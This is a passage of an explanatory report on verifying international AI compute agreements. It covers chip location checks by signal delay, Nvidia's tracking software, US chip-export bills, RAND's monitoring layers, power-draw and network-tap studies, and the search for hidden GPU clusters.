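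A state that wants to keep a treaty alive fits CNAS's "covertly adversarial" setting, in which tamper-evident chips and inspections are enough to deter it from cheating. If a state openly withdraws, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, signs of tampering no longer matter. Only expiring licences in tamper-proof chips would still restrain it, and few governments would give a rival that power in advance. Chips that report on their use therefore look more acceptable for a treaty than chips that outsiders can switch off.

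### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Location is the easiest thing for a chip to report. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the message travels both ways, so a reply within t milliseconds means the chip is within about 150·t km of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer.

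A server in Singapore can test whether a chip is in a nearby data centre, as claimed, by timing its reply. The nearest point on the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 13 milliseconds. A faster reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, but a chip close to the server can still reply well within that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

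The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a small device in Singapore could then respond in its place while the chip is used in China. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The issuer then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but needs inspectors or an expiring licence to act.

Signal delay is better suited to catching smugglers than to verifying a treaty. An exporter wants to know whether a chip has crossed a border, whereas a treaty's Verifier wants to know whether a chip that is legal in its host country is still at its declared site. An uncertainty of one millisecond, or 150 km, could hide a move to a secret building in the next town. A landmark server inside the data centre would give a much tighter limit, but inspectors would have to install it and protect it from the Prover.

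### Tracking in products and law by December 2026

Some Nvidia customers already use such a system. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (young companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay and server data to check whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the results will be available for audits by the US Commerce Department.

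Tracking, which was optional when Reber defended it in 2025, is now mandatory for those customers. The tool shows that remote location checks are practical on a commercial scale. But it offers China no assurance, because an American company operates it and an American agency audits the results.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against smuggling. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists signal delay as one option, along with periodic audits at the customer's site and periodic certification by an American company that controls the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that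 audits described only as "periodic" need not be a surprise, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately responding, "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its own software, however, undermines the claim that location checks are infeasible. Foster plans another bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. That would bring American law much closer to the CNAS proposal.

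The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of early December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators intended to add it, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

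That ban would make American chips less useful for verifying a treaty, because China would have fewer of them and their built-in controls would cover less of its compute. A US-Chinese agreement would then need comparable controls in Huawei's chips, in a form that American engineers could examine and trust.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready long before a secure one. The main examples are:

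| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' usage records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Needs research and development | Secure FLOP counters, attestation that resists attacks by states, chip-enforced licences, off-switches |
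| Speculative | Networking limits built into chips, approval of training runs by several governments |

The CNAS operating licence and RAND's offline licence both need research and development. The fixed set is speculative, and so is requiring approval from several governments, which is the main answer to China's concern about American control. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. But existing products are far from providing the controls a treaty would need.

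An off-switch that needs few transistors may still be difficult to build. One design by James Petrie would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each able to stop part of it when the licence runs out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave room for protection against attackers who cause voltage glitches or infer secret keys from power use. Nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks.

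Ansari cites the CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If chipmakers began a full effort at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement that has to work sooner would need methods that do not depend on new chips, such as monitoring devices attached externally.

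## Monitoring untrusted chips and finding hidden ones: the work of 2025 and 2026

Until chips with built-in controls are widespread, inspectors would have to monitor the ones already in use. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and four co-authors published the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out how governments could do this. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and AI policy. The paper covers only large-scale work, in which thousands of AI chips run for several months.

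Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking declared compute and ruling out undeclared compute. For declared compute, the Verifier must confirm that the Prover did the work it reported and that this work followed the rules. For undeclared compute, the Verifier must rule out secret work in known data centres and the existence of undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these four checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check. Re-running training segments would achieve little if a rival could keep 50,000 chips in a building inspectors didn't know about.

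### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could perform all four checks on its own.

| Layer | What the Verifier would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's code and data | The supplier may be on the Prover's side |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The busiest connections are inside proprietary hardware |
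| Power meters and other physical sensors | Traces of how hard the chips are working | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews with employees | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

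Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the closest view of what the chips are doing, but they have the same weaknesses as the 2024 designs. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so inspectors could add them to chips already in use, and the makers of these devices could put security ahead of speed.

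A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between parts of a computing cluster. A trusted cluster compares the sample with the work the Prover declared. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to fit them. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but reveal less. In either case, the Prover has to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

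Sensors work more like an audit. If an operator declares a job that should draw 6 megawatts for ten days but the meter shows 8, the operator has to account for the other 2. Inspectors estimate what the job should draw by re-running samples of it on trusted chips. A declared job that takes longer than necessary is also suspicious, because the chips may have been doing something else part of the time.

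The Prover must also be sure that the devices are not spying on it. Baker and colleagues recommend open designs and random teardowns, as already proposed for chips, along with strict limits on what each device can transmit. Putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them, while putting one on every rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Funding for this research was still small when they wrote. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, about the price of 140 H100s, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general.

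### Tests of sensors and taps

Researchers have since tested sensors on single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 per cent using the chips' own reported measurements, which a state might falsify. Both teams also disguised some of the training. The most effective disguise cut detection to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An additional test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98 per cent.

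Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss a kind it has never seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work, so that it flags anything else. The permitted work was idling and inference (running a finished model). On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

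The recordings are this method's weak point. If the Prover trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they run themselves. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific program. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights (Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many) and did not test a sensor shared by several chips.

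Measuring how much a chip has computed is harder than detecting training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

P = r·F + P₀

- F is the number of operations per second.
- r is the energy that each operation uses.
- P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits.

A meter measures only P. On an Nvidia A100, r varied about 25-fold with the format and values of the numbers, so the same amount of electricity could cover very different amounts of compute. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. If the Verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions considered, the figure falls to 0.059. Both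 figures are upper limits that a real cheat might not be able to reach.

If the 0.059 fraction also applied to H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could hide up to 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. This extrapolation is not in the paper. Power meters therefore look more useful for recognising training than for enforcing a FLOP limit at the biggest sites.

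A single meter on a building's main supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. During training, the chips compute and then exchange results in step, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using such a meter to detect this rhythm. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings. At that rate, a site that was not training AI would trigger about three false alarms a day. When they combined the evidence from a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, where other repetitive work could produce a similar rhythm.

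Work on network taps has mostly produced designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would send the Verifier a hash of all the data that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash and have a trusted cluster compare it with the declared work. An optical splitter would give the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover could check that only hashes leave the building.

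If the Prover misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving through the monitored cables, but it does not prevent the training itself, and inspectors would still have to stop the results from leaving the building by other routes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

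Baker and colleagues mention one pilot involving a government body, in which the UK AI Security Institute used existing chip security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Everyone involved wanted the tests to work, so the pilot provides little evidence of how such features would hold up against a hostile state.

If these methods prove inadequate, a much cruder option is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft by Scher and colleagues, would require this for any chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than determining what it is computing, but the owner would also lose all of the chip's lawful uses.

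### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large-scale secret training needs people as well as chips. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off potential informants. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward. Inspectors would also interview employees who had not come forward and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

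These methods need little new technology and could start quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. As an invented example, suppose that each person involved independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year. Among 287 people, the chance of at least one report is 94 per cent. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report falls to 25 per cent. If the project instead involves only 20 carefully chosen people, each with the original 1 per cent chance, it is 18 per cent. A programme that works in an open society could therefore fail in a police state. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, since it already does a growing share of programming and research.

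National intelligence agencies have the advantage of not needing the Prover's cooperation. A state that expels inspectors also ends the interviews and cuts off the rival's sensors, while the rival's spies can carry on. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But a government that accuses a rival using secret intelligence may be unwilling to reveal its source, and other countries may not believe the accusation.

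Employees and spies can also protect the technical methods from tampering. To alter thousands of chips or sensors, a state would need engineers who knew about the plan, and any of them might reveal it.

### How many chips are missing from public records

Sensors and taps are useful only in buildings that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

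Epoch AI put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public sources, so the rest are not necessarily hidden. An agreement would require owners to declare their sites, which would probably reveal where most of the remaining chips are on the first day.

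Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces, so a hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller.

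Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need large cooling plants that look out of place on a modest building, whereas smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial property. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a search to find most sites of at least that size if a state does not try to hide them. If it does, they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

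The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are also very uncertain about deliberate concealment. They do not examine legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

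### What a hidden cluster could train

Whether a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips matters depends on the agreement's threshold. Four of the eight proposals specify one. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would both set it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

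The table below shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach these thresholds if each H100 had a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and sustained 40 per cent of it. The table is not from Koopmanschap and Barten's paper.

| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
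| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP looks enforceable with present methods. A cluster just small enough to escape satellites would take about eight years to reach that limit, and the model would be obsolete by then. To finish within a year, a state would have to hide close to 100,000 chips. A ban at 10^24 FLOP looks harder to enforce, because a state could break it in a month with 1,000 chips drawing about one megawatt. Satellites would probably miss them, so the Verifier would depend on chip records, informants and spies.

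Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, whatever it is used for. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s at top speed), and Aguirre would prohibit those above 10^20 (100,000 H100s). These are also the two ends of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, but no satellite could find a cluster near that threshold.

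### Falling compute needs and the control of chip production

A search that works today will gradually become less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and training it in 290 days would require 1,250 H100s instead of 10,000. To keep covering such models, the parties would have to lower the threshold and look for smaller sites, which are much more common. One 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Better chips add to the problem because each generation fits more computing speed into the same 10 megawatts.

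In reply, Koopmanschap and Barten propose monitoring production, as Shavit also did. Inspectors would need to watch very few companies, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, hidden stocks cannot grow, so one large search for hidden chips when the agreement begins would be enough. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, since they would have so few factories to close.

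This is probably the strongest answer available, but it requires China to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, including those it is building to escape dependence on foreign suppliers. It also freezes only the number of hidden chips. With the compute needed for a given ability halving every year, 50,000 chips hidden at the start could do after three years what would have taken 400,000 on the day of signing. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given level of ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences, and states could extend that time by limiting chip production and perhaps the most compute-intensive research into better algorithms.
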